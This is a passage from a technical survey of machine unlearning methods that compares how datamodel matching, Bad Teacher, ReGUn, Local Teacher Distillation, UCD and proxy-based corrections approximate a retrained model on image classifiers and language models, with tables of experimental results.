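For their main results, the researchers trained 20,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Each run took about half the compute of a full run, so the total was roughly equal to 10,000 retrainings. They left this out of the compute reported for each deletion because the same coefficients can serve many requests. They also found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning, which reduces the total to about 500 retrainings. Even with 1,000 models, a developer would need hundreds of deletion requests before the method used less compute than retraining each time.

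The experiments tested only a single request, not a series. The researchers warn that after many updates the model may have changed so much that the coefficients need to be re-estimated. The lack of tests on a series is an important gap because the savings depend on reusing the coefficients.

Better predictions did not always lead to much better unlearning. As the number of models rose from 1,000 to 40,000, the coefficients kept getting better at predicting the effect of removing random parts of the data, but the improvement in KLoM levelled off. The researchers suggest this is because unlearning requires predictions about small groups of related images, which is a different task from predicting the effect of large random removals.

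*TRAK* (2023) instead estimates the influences from each example's gradients, treating the trained network as approximately linear around its current weights. With 300 checkpoints, it needed a thousandth of the computation of the regression method, or about ten retrainings by the estimate above. DMM with these estimates matched the retrained models less closely, but it still clearly beat the earlier unlearning methods. This result matters more for practical use than the one with 20,000 models.

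*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) predicts a retrained model's outputs more accurately than earlier methods, but it has to trace the calculation back through the whole training run. This lets it compute exactly how a small change in the weight of each training example would alter a particular model's output. When random 1% subsets were removed from CIFAR-10, the correlation between its predicted losses and those of retrained models was 0.96, against about 0.25 for existing methods. The correlation was 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. The predictions were less accurate when 20% of the data was removed.

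But each test example takes three to five times as much compute as training a model. Matching on 100 forget images and 2,000 retained ones would take as much compute as 6,300 to 10,500 training runs and would give only one number per image, whereas DMM needs a logit for every class. Ilyas and Engstrom mention near-perfect unlearning as a possible use but did not attempt it, and their tests removed random examples, which is the easier case.

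### Errors on the retain set

With both real and predicted targets, the unlearned model's outputs on some retained and validation images still differed noticeably from those of the retrained models, and the differences were largest on retained images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning partly reverses the overfitting from the original training run. A network trained repeatedly on the same images becomes unusually confident about them. The retrained model is also overconfident about the retained images, so a good match should preserve that overconfidence, but fine-tuning on a small sample may reduce it on retained images outside the sample.

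For most users this would be harmless, since the model would still classify those photographs correctly. But an average over all images would hide it. It also means a close match on the forget set does not guarantee one on the retained data. The researchers suggest choosing the retained sample more carefully, rather than at random, but did not test this.

### Why matching is fast in ridge regression

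Missing targets may not be the only reason that oracle matching does well. To look for others, Georgiev and colleagues returned to their ridge regression, a model with 400 weights and 100 training points, five of which were removed. In this setting, ordinary gradient descent on the retain set is certain to reach the correct answer eventually. With a moderate penalty on large weights, oracle matching reached it much faster.

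With 400 weights and 95 retained points, the weights can change in many directions without affecting the predictions for any retained point. Less than 0.01% of the required change lay outside these directions. Gradient descent on the retain set moves the weights in these directions only through the penalty, which slowly shrinks them. Oracle matching also trains on the forgotten points, which moves the weights directly in the required directions. When the researchers ran it on the retained points alone, it made almost no progress.

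Their theorem shows that gradient descent multiplies the error by (1 − 2ηλ) at each step in the directions that the retained points cannot influence, where η is the step size and λ is the penalty strength. If ηλ is 0.001, halving this error takes about 350 steps. A stronger penalty speeds this up, and when the researchers made it a hundred times stronger, gradient descent slightly outperformed oracle matching.

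That advantage disappeared when each step used only a small random batch, as in neural network training. With a suitable fixed step size, oracle matching's expected squared error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps t, while gradient descent's cannot shrink faster than 1/t². At the correct solution, oracle matching has zero error on every point, so no batch pushes the weights away. Ridge regression balances the points against each other and against the penalty, so individual batches keep pulling the weights off the solution.

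The theorems assume exact outputs from the correct model. They support oracle matching but do not show how much error in predicted outputs the method can tolerate. A neural network also has no unique correct solution to converge to.

### Language models

Georgiev and colleagues left language models to future work, mainly because they have so many outputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier produces ten logits per image, while a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens produces five million over a 50-token answer. A direct extension of DMM would need a separate set of influences for each logit.

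The targets themselves make as much sense for text as for images. In a blog post about the work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of a plain sentence from *Harry Potter* about a man making telephone calls and shouting. Other novels and even legal cases contain similar sentences, so a model never trained on the book might still predict much of this one. Making a model fail on every sentence in the book would damage its ordinary English.

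*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested oracle matching with a real clean teacher on small language models, with 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained students to match the teacher's token probabilities using forward KL divergence. The students learned from English and Korean text in one experiment and from arithmetic and English in the other. The researchers then ran relearning tests, because matching outputs does not prove that an ability has been removed from the weights.

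Nobody appears to have used datamodels to predict a clean language model's outputs for unlearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses data attribution as a reward signal, training the model to give answers that the attribution method no longer traces to the forget set. It does not estimate what a clean model would answer. Other researchers predict the clean outputs from pairs of smaller proxy models.

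The closest successor is SHIFT, a method by Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*. It applies when a model learned the forget set during fine-tuning and the developer still has the weights from before. Their reference is those earlier weights fine-tuned on the retain set alone, so it is not a model trained from scratch. SHIFT predicts this reference's outputs in three steps:

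1. Move the fine-tuned model's weights halfway back to their earlier values, which undoes half of everything it learned in fine-tuning.
2. Train briefly on the retain set, to restore what the retained data can teach.
3. Measure how the token probabilities on forget answers have changed, and double the change.

If the network were exactly linear in its weights and the brief training ran to completion, only half of what the forget set alone had taught would still be missing after the second step. Doubling the change would then give the reference's outputs exactly. Suppose the log-probability of a memorised token drops from −0.1 to −0.9. Doubling the drop gives a target of −1.7, which lowers the token's probability from 90% to about 18% before rescaling. The student trains on these targets for forget answers and on the original model's outputs for retained ones. SHIFT runs four rounds, each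 starting from the updated model, because each prediction is accurate only for small changes. The first round uses the measured change as is, because doubling is least reliable there.

Real networks are nonlinear, so Luong and Chen checked the prediction against a reference model on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. The doubled change, measured on the original model, recovered about 80% of the true drop in log-probability on forget answers. It also raised the log-probability of text about authors the model had never seen by nearly one nat per token, so SHIFT uses the prediction only on forget answers.

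Luong and Chen tested SHIFT on Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. Averaged over four measures of forgetting on TOFU, its distance from the reference was 0.019, compared with 0.071 for the next best of eleven other methods, all at their default settings. When they doubled the training time, two of the three comparison methods went past the reference, while SHIFT stayed close to it. Oracle matching showed the same stability on image classifiers, whereas SHIFT was tested on text and used predicted targets.

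SHIFT's results on news articles were more mixed. It lowered the score for repeating the articles word for word from 0.579 to 0.235, close to the reference's 0.202. But the score for answering questions about their content fell only from 0.644 to 0.572, less than a quarter of the way to the reference's 0.328.

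## What can replace the missing reference in an image classifier?

Datamodel matching can predict a retrained model's outputs, but only after hundreds of training runs. Researchers working on image classifiers have tried four sources of targets that need much less compute: an untrained network, a network trained briefly on the retain set, a small network trained on images similar to the forget set, and the original model's outputs on images it wasn't trained on. All four give unlearning a fixed end point, which SCRUB lacks. Their success depends on how close that end point is to a retrained model's outputs.

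### An untrained teacher

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, introduced a method that later papers call Bad Teacher. The student starts as a copy of the original model and learns from two teachers. The competent teacher is the original model, and the incompetent teacher is a network with random weights. The loss on an image x depends on which set it belongs to:

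- for a retain image, KL(p_orig(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x))
- for a forget image, KL(p_rand(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x))

Training uses all the forget images and a small sample of the retained ones. It needs no extra trained model and no information about how the developer trained the original.

An untrained network hasn't learned to favour any class, so its probabilities tend to be fairly even. With ten classes, the target for a photograph of a dog is about 10% "dog", even if a retrained model would recognise the dog easily.

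Chundawat and colleagues knew that pure guessing was the wrong goal. Their example is a classifier that learns from many kinds of aeroplane and then has to forget Boeings. It should still recognise most Boeings as aeroplanes, as a model retrained without them would. If it consistently labels them as animals or mushrooms, an observer could suspect deliberate removal.

To measure how random a model's answers are, they proposed the zero retrain forgetting (ZRF) score:

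ZRF = 1 − [average over forget images x of JS(p_θ(· | x), p_rand(· | x))]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence. The score approaches 1 as the model's outputs approach the untrained teacher's. The ideal score is the one the retrained model would get, and Chundawat and colleagues suggest estimating it from the model's score on test images.

By that standard, Bad Teacher overshot in its own experiments. It trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the hundred classes merged into twenty broad ones, then removed one of the original classes, such as the babies in "people". The last two columns of the table give a membership inference attack's estimate of the probability that the forget images were in the training data.

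| Forgotten class | Accuracy, retrained (%) | Accuracy, student (%) | ZRF, retrained | ZRF, student | Attack, retrained | Attack, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 3 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Baby | 82 | 77 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Sea | 83 | 84 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The student recognises pictures of the sea about as often as the retrained model does, but its output probabilities are much closer to the untrained teacher's. The retrained model never saw the sea pictures and still gets an attack estimate of 0.88, so the student's 0.42 is a sign of overshooting, although Chundawat and colleagues count a lower estimate as better. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, accuracy also fell too far. The retrained model classified 92% of the pictures of babies correctly and the student only 77%.

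Mirlach and colleagues used a stronger attack and found the same problem. They removed a random 1% of the training images from Swin-T, a transformer trained on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. Their attack compares the student's probability for the correct label with the average from four models that never saw the forget set. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a random forgotten image as more likely to be a training example than a random unseen one. The AUC was 88% for the original model, 50% for the retrained model and 25% for Bad Teacher. An attacker who reversed the ranking for Bad Teacher would therefore rank 75% of these pairs correctly, even though its accuracy on the forget set was only two percentage points from the retrained model's.

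Bad Teacher can also leave traces inside the network, as *RULER* (2026) found with a simplified version on tabular data. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports attacks that restore much of the accuracy on a forgotten class.

### A partially trained proxy

A developer can train a new network on the retain set, stop partway, and use it as the reference in place of a fully retrained one. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) call such a network an unlearning proxy in *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning*. It has the same architecture as the original model and trains for a few epochs.

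The proxy is one part of their method, ConMU. ConMU first discards images that the model finds very easy or very hard, then adds random noise to the remaining forget images. It fine-tunes the original model on these noisy images and the selected retained ones with the loss

L(θ) = [ordinary training loss] + γ · KL(p_proxy ‖ p_θ)

Both terms apply to retained images and forget images, so the student copies the proxy on retained images too and still trains on noisy versions of the images it is supposed to forget.

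Liu and colleagues used ConMU to make a ResNet-18 unlearn a random 20% of CIFAR-10's training images. This took 60 seconds, compared with 934 for retraining. The unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set was 81.2%, close to the retrained model's 80.5%, but its accuracy on the retained images was only 81.8%, compared with 91.5% for the retrained model. Copying a half-trained network may have contributed to this loss, but so may the noise and the discarded images.

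In a separate test, Liu and colleagues varied the proxy's training from zero to eight epochs. They scored each student as exp(−s), where s is the sum of its relative differences from the retrained model in forget accuracy, retain accuracy and vulnerability to a membership attack. A perfect match scores 1. Going from two epochs to three raised the score by 26% and the total running time from 68 to 83 seconds. Later epochs helped less. As the running time rose from 100 to 167 seconds, the score rose only from 0.776 to 0.812, with s falling from about 0.25 to 0.21.

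The proxy's prediction for a photograph can be uncertain for two reasons. The proxy wasn't trained on that photograph, which is the effect the student should copy, but it also hasn't finished learning what dogs look like. The student copies both kinds of uncertainty. More training reduces the second kind, but the compute required approaches that of full retraining. The reference that Chen and colleagues trained on a random part of the retain set has a similar problem, because it learned from fewer photographs of dogs than a retrained model would.

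### A small teacher trained on similar images

A poor target on the forget set can also damage the model's answers on other images. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) compared unlearned and retrained models image by image. When they removed the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits, the digits that the network represented most similarly to 9 lost the most accuracy. This happened with both gradient ascent and training on random labels.

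They proved a version of this result for linear regression. Suppose the model unlearns one example, with features x_f, by gradient ascent. Compared with retraining, the expected extra squared error on a retained example x_q is approximately

c · σ² · ⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ is the inner product of the two feature vectors, and c does not depend on x_q. For feature vectors of equal length, an example with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the forgotten one suffers nine times as much damage as an example with a similarity of 0.3.

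Fine-tuning on the retain set repairs only some of the damage from random labelling. Dolgova and Stich analysed this in a logistic regression with at least as many weights as training examples. Fine-tuning on the entire retain set brought the model back into agreement with the retrained model on every retained example, but not on new examples that resemble the forgotten ones. A model can therefore be highly accurate on the retain set and still have damage that users would notice on new images. They concluded that the forget set needed better targets.

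Their method, Local Teacher Distillation, gets these targets from a small network:

1. Use the original model's last hidden layer to represent every image as a vector, and average the vectors of the forget set.
2. Select the retained images whose vectors are most similar to that average.
3. Train a small network on these images with their correct labels.
4. Record its probabilities for each forget image, keeping only the three most likely classes and rescaling them to sum to one.
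5. Fine-tune the original model on these targets for the forget set and on the correct labels for the retain set.

Without a retrained model, the researchers choose how many similar images to use by taking one gradient-ascent step on a copy of the original model and checking on which retained images its accuracy drops.

They tested the method on CIFAR-100 by making a ResNet-56 forget half of the couch images, with a ResNet-8 as the teacher. The retrained model, which still learned from the other half, classified 47.4% of the forgotten images correctly. The student classified 53.4% correctly, compared with 73.2% after random labelling. The procedure took 227 seconds, about a seventh of the time retraining took.

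Averages over all classes can hide damage to a single class, as the results for the remaining couches show. Influence unlearning, which directly estimates how a deletion would change the weights, had the second-best overall match with retraining. But its accuracy on retained couches was 74.6%, against 99.7% for the retrained model and 97.4% for Local Teacher Distillation. On new couches, the retrained model scored 49.6% and Local Teacher Distillation 43.0%, so Local Teacher Distillation still did some damage. Random labelling happened to come closest to the retrained model on new couches, with 50.2%.

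The teacher's training images mattered a great deal. A teacher trained on the most similar images classified 47.9% of the removed couches correctly, almost the same as the retrained model. A teacher trained on randomly chosen images classified only 0.3% correctly, and its student's accuracy on the removed couches fell to 20.0%. Neither teacher was trained on the forget data, but the second had learned too little about couches to be a useful reference.

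Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern with five other classes, with 90% of a class removed, and with a small vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers. Every test removed part of a single class, so one average vector could represent the forget set. For a mixture of unrelated images, they suggest selecting neighbours separately for each image or cluster, possibly with several teachers.

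### ReGUn: average answers on unseen images

ReGUn, short for Reference-Guided Unlearning, needs no second model at all. Mirlach and colleagues use the original model as the teacher but run it only on held-out images, which were never in its training data. SCRUB+R also uses unseen images to estimate how a retrained model would behave, but it takes only an error rate from them, whereas ReGUn takes a probability for every class. Each training step works as follows:

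1. Draw a batch B_f of forget images and a batch B_r of retained images.
2. Count how many forget images there are of each class.
3. Draw a batch B_h of held-out images with the same number from each class.
4. Run the original model on the held-out images and average its probabilities to get a single distribution q.
5. Update the student to bring its output on every forget image closer to q, while training it on the correct labels of the retained images.

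The target and the loss are

q = average over held-out images x in B_h of p_orig(· | x)

L(θ) = λ_f · [average over x in B_f of KL(q ‖ p_θ(· | x))] + λ_r · [average over (x, y) in B_r of −ln p_θ(y | x)]

The weights λ_f and λ_r balance forgetting against accuracy on the retain set. The original model is frozen, so the target stays fixed as the student changes. The only significant extra work is running the original model on the held-out images, which a developer can do once in advance.

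All the forget images in a batch share one averaged target because there is no obvious way to pair each one with a held-out image. The output for one photograph of a dog may be a poor target for another, and Mirlach and colleagues wanted to avoid the noise from bad pairings. Averaging also reduces the differences between the original model's outputs and a retrained model's.

But the shared target can be a strange output for a particular image. In this invented example, the batch contains two dogs, a cat and a truck, and the table shows the original model's probabilities for four held-out images of the same classes.

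| Held-out image | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Dog | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Cat | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Truck | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| **Shared target q** | **0.45** | **0.30** | **0.25** |

The loss pulls the student's prediction for the forgotten truck towards 45% "dog" and 25% "truck", although a retrained model would probably recognise the truck. In a batch of 128 images drawn evenly from CIFAR-10's ten classes, the target would give each class about 10%, close to an untrained teacher's output, even though Mirlach and colleagues distinguish their target from a uniform distribution. With Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes, an image's own class would get only about 1%.

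The student doesn't end up guessing, because it also trains on the correct labels of many similar retained images, and unlearning lasts only ten or twenty passes through the forget set. Its final confidence is a compromise between the two terms and depends on the weights and the learning rate, which the researchers tuned for each setting.

### How close ReGUn comes to retraining

Mirlach and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets, and the AUC of their membership attack. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each method and the retrained model on these four measures after removing random images. SalUn trains on random labels but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. AMUN uses adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the model misclassify them.

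| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: 1% removed | 10% | 50% | Swin-T, Tiny-ImageNet: 1% removed | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.88 | 3.88 | 4.79 | 19.21 | 19.58 | 23.58 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.94 | 2.39 | 2.37 | 6.83 | 6.99 | 6.72 |
| SalUn | 1.64 | 2.48 | 2.00 | 3.73 | 7.03 | 5.36 |
| AMUN | 3.94 | 1.46 | 1.84 | 6.55 | 5.93 | 5.34 |
| ReGUn | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.48 | 5.82 | 3.05 | 1.37 |

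The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence about which method is best, because even the original model is less than five points from retraining and the leading methods differ only slightly. ReGUn's gap of 1.21 at 1% also depends on the attack. With a simpler attack based only on the loss, its gap was 2.22, slightly worse than the 2.02 for plain fine-tuning on the retain set.

Swin-T is a harder test because it classified nearly all its training images correctly but only about 61% of new ones. ReGUn had the smallest gap of the methods tested when 10% or 50% of the images were removed. At 10%, the membership attack had an AUC of 49.9% against ReGUn, almost exactly chance, and 28.2% against Bad Teacher.

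This lowered test accuracy. At 10%, ReGUn's was 52.7%, against 59.3% for the retrained model and 55.7% for Bad Teacher. At 1%, ReGUn's was 52.3%, while Bad Teacher's was 60.6%, almost the same as retraining. Bad Teacher therefore preserved more of the transformer's general ability but made the forgotten images much easier to identify. The average gap does not show this difference.

ReGUn needs held-out images from the same distribution as the training data, so a developer who trained on every available image would have to collect more. It doesn't need many. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images removed, reducing the held-out set from about 4,500 images to about five made little difference. Swin-T needed more variety. With half its training images removed, the gap was 6.37 with about nine held-out images, 1.37 with about ninety and 1.42 with all nine thousand.

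Matching the classes of the held-out images helped only modestly. Drawing the images at random instead, with the same settings otherwise, raised the CIFAR-10 gap at 1% removal from 1.49 to 1.52. The largest benefit for Swin-T came at 50% removal, where matching reduced the gap from 1.82 to 1.34. These small effects are consistent with a target that contains only coarse information about each image.

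### The original model as teacher

The original model learned from the forget set, which could make it a poor source of clean answers. To test this, Mirlach and colleagues replaced it with a retrained model and ran both on held-out images. The table shows the average gap to retraining. Its values for random images differ slightly from those above because the researchers fixed the settings instead of tuning them for each version.

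| Images removed | ResNet-18: original as teacher | ResNet-18: retrained as teacher | Swin-T: original as teacher | Swin-T: retrained as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 1.49 | 1.70 | 4.68 | 5.76 |
| Random 10% | 1.99 | 2.02 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Random 50% | 1.64 | 1.54 | 1.34 | 1.36 |
| Half of a class or group | 2.47 | 2.40 | 5.67 | 5.32 |
| A whole class or group | 1.73 | 0.79 | 4.72 | 4.42 |

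For random images, the original model was about as good a teacher as the retrained one. The two models gave different answers on individual images, especially those in the forget set. For Swin-T, they disagreed 2.7 to 4.0 times as much on forget images as on held-out ones. But ReGUn never runs the teacher on the forget images, and after averaging, only 2.6% to 11.5% of the disagreement on held-out images remained in the shared target. Switching teachers changed the target less than drawing a different batch of held-out images did.

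A retrained model adds little as the teacher in ReGUn, because ReGUn averages its outputs over other images. Oracle matching uses the retrained model's output on each forget image, which ReGUn's averaging leaves out, so the original model may not be able to replace a retrained one there.

Removing a whole class is different because the retrained model was never trained on that class. If the forget set contained every dog in the training data, held-out images of the same class would all be dogs. The original model would classify most of them correctly, so ReGUn would teach the student to predict "dog". In the class-removal tests, the researchers therefore drew held-out images at random from all classes, but the original model still gave the removed class some probability. On CIFAR-10, the student classified 3.4% of the removed images correctly with the original model as teacher and none with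 the retrained model.

For Swin-T, which had to forget groups of 20 related classes, these figures were 1.4% and 0.02%. When only half of a class or group was removed, both teachers had learned from the other half, and the choice between them again made little difference.

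## Can a smaller model or a model from another family be the reference?

Local Teacher Distillation used a teacher much smaller than its student, which worked because the teacher only had to recognise images similar to the forget set. Predicting text is harder because it takes grammar and general knowledge as well as the facts to be forgotten. But training a small language model without the forget data takes far less compute than retraining a large one. A developer can then train the large model to copy the small model's answers on forget prompts. Alternatively, the developer can train two small models, one with the forget data and one without, and apply only the difference between them to the large model.

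### Copying a small clean model

In direct matching, the small clean model supplies p_ref in the KL objective. But it has less knowledge of topics outside the forget data than a retrained large model would, and the student is also trained to reproduce those gaps.

In the birthplace example, the reference gives Leeds, London and York probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. Suppose small models tend to double York's weight. After rescaling, the small clean model's probabilities are about 0.08, 0.46 and 0.46. A student that matches them has forgotten Leeds, but it has also learned a mistake about York that is unrelated to the forget data. ConMU's half-trained proxy had the same weakness. With text, the student can also learn mistakes about ordinary words, because it copies the small model at every position in a forget passage.

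### Using only the difference

Difference matching starts from the large original model's probabilities, p_large, and corrects them with two small models. One, p_full, learned from the forget data, and the other, p_clean, did not:

log q(t) = log p_large(t) + η · [log p_clean(t) − log p_full(t)] − constant

The formula multiplies each token's probability by (p_clean / p_full)^η, where η sets the strength of the correction, and the constant makes the results sum to one. If both small models give "York" twice the probability they should, the two errors cancel in the ratio.

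Suppose p_large is still (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), p_full is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), and p_clean is (0.10, 0.60, 0.30), which is also the reference distribution. The ratios p_clean / p_full are 1/6 for Leeds, 2 for London and 3 for York. The table shows the result and its forward KL divergence from the reference for several values of η.

| η | Leeds | London | York | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
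| 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1.7 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

With η = 1, the correction leaves much of the fact in place, because the small model learned it less strongly than the large one did. Learning the fact multiplied the odds of Leeds over London by 12 in the small pair, from 1/6 to 2, and by 67.5 in the large model, from 1/6 to 11.25. The correction divides the large model's odds by only 12, which leaves them at about 0.94 instead of 1/6. Raising η to 1.7 divides the odds by 12^1.7, or about 68, which is close to the 67.5 needed.

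Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) state in *UCD* that if the forget data changed the small model's log-probabilities m times as much as the large model's for every token, then η = 1/m recovers the retrained model's outputs exactly. In the example, m is about 0.59. The less firmly the small model learned the fact, the smaller m is and the larger η has to be.

The condition is strong because a single η must work for every prompt. A small model may memorise a frequently repeated fact almost as firmly as a large one does, but not learn an obscure fact at all. For the obscure fact, p_full and p_clean agree, so the correction is zero and no value of η removes the fact. A larger η also amplifies any differences between the small models that are unrelated to the forget data.

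### Tests on Llama 2

Suriyakumar and colleagues used pairs of Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters to correct a model with 13 billion, and pairs with 13 billion to correct one with 70 billion. In each pair, they fine-tuned one model on the forget set alone and the other on the retain set alone.

One test used BBC news articles published after Llama 2's training data ended, so the small models had not seen them before fine-tuning. Scores below are out of 100. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is similar to gradient ascent but diverges more slowly, and the test combined it with a loss on the retain set.

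| Model | Repeating forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 |
| UCD | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 |
| NPO | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 |

UCD came close to retraining on all three measures, while NPO overshot. The researchers tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the best was 1 for the news articles and either 0.5 or 1 for TOFU's invented authors. They did not try the values above 1 that a weaker pair would need, and the models in both of their pairs were fairly large.

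On TOFU, the corrected 70-billion-parameter model did not match the retrained model on retained and general knowledge. It scored about 62%, compared with about 45% for the retrained model. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute gains of this kind to contrastive decoding, which UCD is based on and which other researchers have found to improve text. The choice of training data may also have contributed. Only one of the two small models was trained on the retain set, so the difference between them also favours answers from that set.

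UCD applies the correction whenever the model runs, so it needs three models to produce each token. Because such methods leave the original weights unchanged, *SoK*, a 2025 survey of unlearning for language models by Ren, Xing and colleagues, classes them as suppressing knowledge rather than removing it. UCD does scale well. Correcting the 70-billion-parameter model took four H200 GPUs, whereas NPO ran out of memory on eight.

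When no clean small model was available, the researchers used a small model already unlearned with another method. The correction then produced better forgetting than that method alone, provided the method had worked reasonably well.

### Two forerunners without a clean model

Two methods from 2024 also correct a large model's outputs with small models, but neither trains a small model without the forget data to serve as p_clean.

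Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, start with two identical copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They freeze one and train the other with ordinary unlearning losses, such as gradient ascent, applied to the 13-billion-parameter model's output plus the difference between the two copies' outputs. The trained copy takes the place of p_clean, but it has no target outputs to match. The method works on a model whose weights developers cannot access, as long as they can see its logits.

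Without targets, the researchers had to decide when the model had forgotten enough. They adjusted the learning rate until the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on forgotten TOFU authors was close to the retrained model's 38.9%. With gradient ascent, matching this one average did not protect the retained data. Overlap on retained authors fell from 96.3% to 41.0%, compared with 95.8% for the retrained model.

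The strength of the correction also mattered. At 0.2, the model still correctly said that one invented author wrote about geology. At 1, the value used in training, it fluently named mythology instead, and at 2 its answer was garbled. So raising the strength is not a safe way to fix undercorrection when the difference between the small models contains more than the forgotten facts.

In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduce unlearning from logit difference (ULD), which trains a small assistant model to do the opposite of unlearning. The assistant combines the original model's output layer and the first 8 of its 32 layers with about 20 million trainable weights. It learns to remember the forget documents and to give every token equal probability on retained ones. Subtracting the assistant's logits from the original model's makes the remembered answers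 less likely and leaves most others unchanged.

In the formula above, ULD uses the assistant as p_full and a uniform distribution as p_clean, so it has no information about what a clean model would answer instead. In the birthplace example, suppose the assistant gives Leeds a high probability and gives London and York equal probabilities. The original model gives London four times the probability of York, and subtraction preserves that ratio at any strength, but the reference model gives London only twice the probability of York.

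Ji and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget 10% of TOFU's authors. A statistical test could not distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one, and the score for retained and general knowledge stayed at 0.62. The overlap with correct answers on retained authors fell from 98.2% to 85.9%, a smaller drop than with any competing method. But for every method, the researchers reported the training epoch that did best on the statistical test, which requires a retrained model. Without paraphrases of the forget data, the test's p-value fell from 0.52 to 10⁻⁹, so the two models were easy to tell apart.

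### What the guarantees cover

All these methods require setting the strength of the correction by hand. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning* (Dine and Furon, 2026) shows how to choose it without a retrained model and proves when the correction helps. The two auxiliary models, which the paper calls proxies, can be any models that give probabilities for the same outputs.

The formula comes from an optimisation problem. The goal is to find the output distribution closest to the original model's, on the condition that it is at least as close to the clean proxy's as to the full proxy's. The formula gives a family of solutions, with η as the weight on that condition.

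Let D(η) be the average forward divergence from the true probabilities in the retained data to the corrected model. Dine and Furon show that

D(η) = D(0) + Z(η) − η · G

G measures how much closer the clean proxy is to those true probabilities than the full proxy is. Z(η) is the average over inputs of ln Σ p_large(t) · (p_clean(t) / p_full(t))^η, where the sum runs over all tokens or classes. In the birthplace example with η = 1, D(0) is 1.80, G is 0.57 and Z is −0.99, which gives 1.80 − 0.57 − 0.99 = 0.24 nats, as in the table.

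Computing Z requires only the original model and the proxies. Z starts at zero, dips below zero if the full proxy resembles the original model more than the clean proxy does, and later rises. Dine and Furon call the point where it returns to zero η_max and find it with a simple numerical search. Their first theorem, which follows directly from the equation, is that if G is not negative, no strength from zero to η_max increases the average divergence.

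In the example, η_max is about 2.8, where the divergence is 0.21 nats. This is far below the original 1.80 nats but higher than at a strength of 1.7. The theorem therefore rules out harm on average but does not identify the best strength. Dine and Furon used η_max in all their experiments and found that it was almost always near the best strength.

Their second theorem does not need the assumption about G. For strengths up to η_max, it bounds the divergence by

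D(η) ≤ (1 − η) · D(0) + η · (error of clean proxy − error of full proxy) + η · (training error + residual)

The training error is that of the original model, and the residual shrinks as the forget set becomes a smaller share of the data. At η = 1 the first term disappears. The second term can be small even when both proxies are poor, as long as they are about equally poor. This is a reason to train both small models the same way, so that their shared mistakes cancel.

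Both theorems concern averages over all inputs, so if the forget set is 1% of the data, an extra error of 2 nats on every forget example adds only 0.02 nats to the average. The assumption about G is also hard to check on the forget set, where it matters most. A developer can use held-out retained data to test whether the clean proxy predicts at least as well as the full one, and Dine and Furon leave the model unchanged if it does not. But nobody knows the right answers on the forget set without retraining. Dine and Furon argue that the forget set has little effect on the average because it is small, but unlearning is supposed to change the model's outputs on that set.

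### Experiments with image proxies

Dine and Furon tested their method only on image classifiers. For most of their proxies, they took each image's features from a trained network and fitted bell curves to the features of each class, instead of using a small network. In their main version, they split every class into forgotten and retained images and fitted all the groups together. Adding a class's two groups gives the full proxy, and using only the retained groups gives the clean one.

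One test applied unlearning methods to a classifier that sorted CIFAR-10 images into vehicles and animals, to make it forget the aeroplanes. Each method could use at most 10% of the retraining time. The divergences are measured from a retrained model, and the "Retrained" row compares two independently retrained models.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten aeroplanes (%) | Divergence, forget set (nats) | Divergence, test set (nats) |
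|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 5.0 | 0.49 |
| Retrained | 59.1 | 0.010 | 0.0011 |
| Proxy correction | 61.9 | 0.48 | 0.062 |
| SCRUB | 4.1 | 29 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 95.7 | 2.7 | 0.27 |

The proxy correction came much closer to retraining than the other methods did, but on the forget set its distance from a retrained model was still about 50 times the distance between two retrained models. The gains were smaller for a ResNet-18, whose features the researchers describe as less informative. They also showed that a student model can learn the corrected outputs quickly and without a stopping rule.

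### Datamodel matching as η = 1

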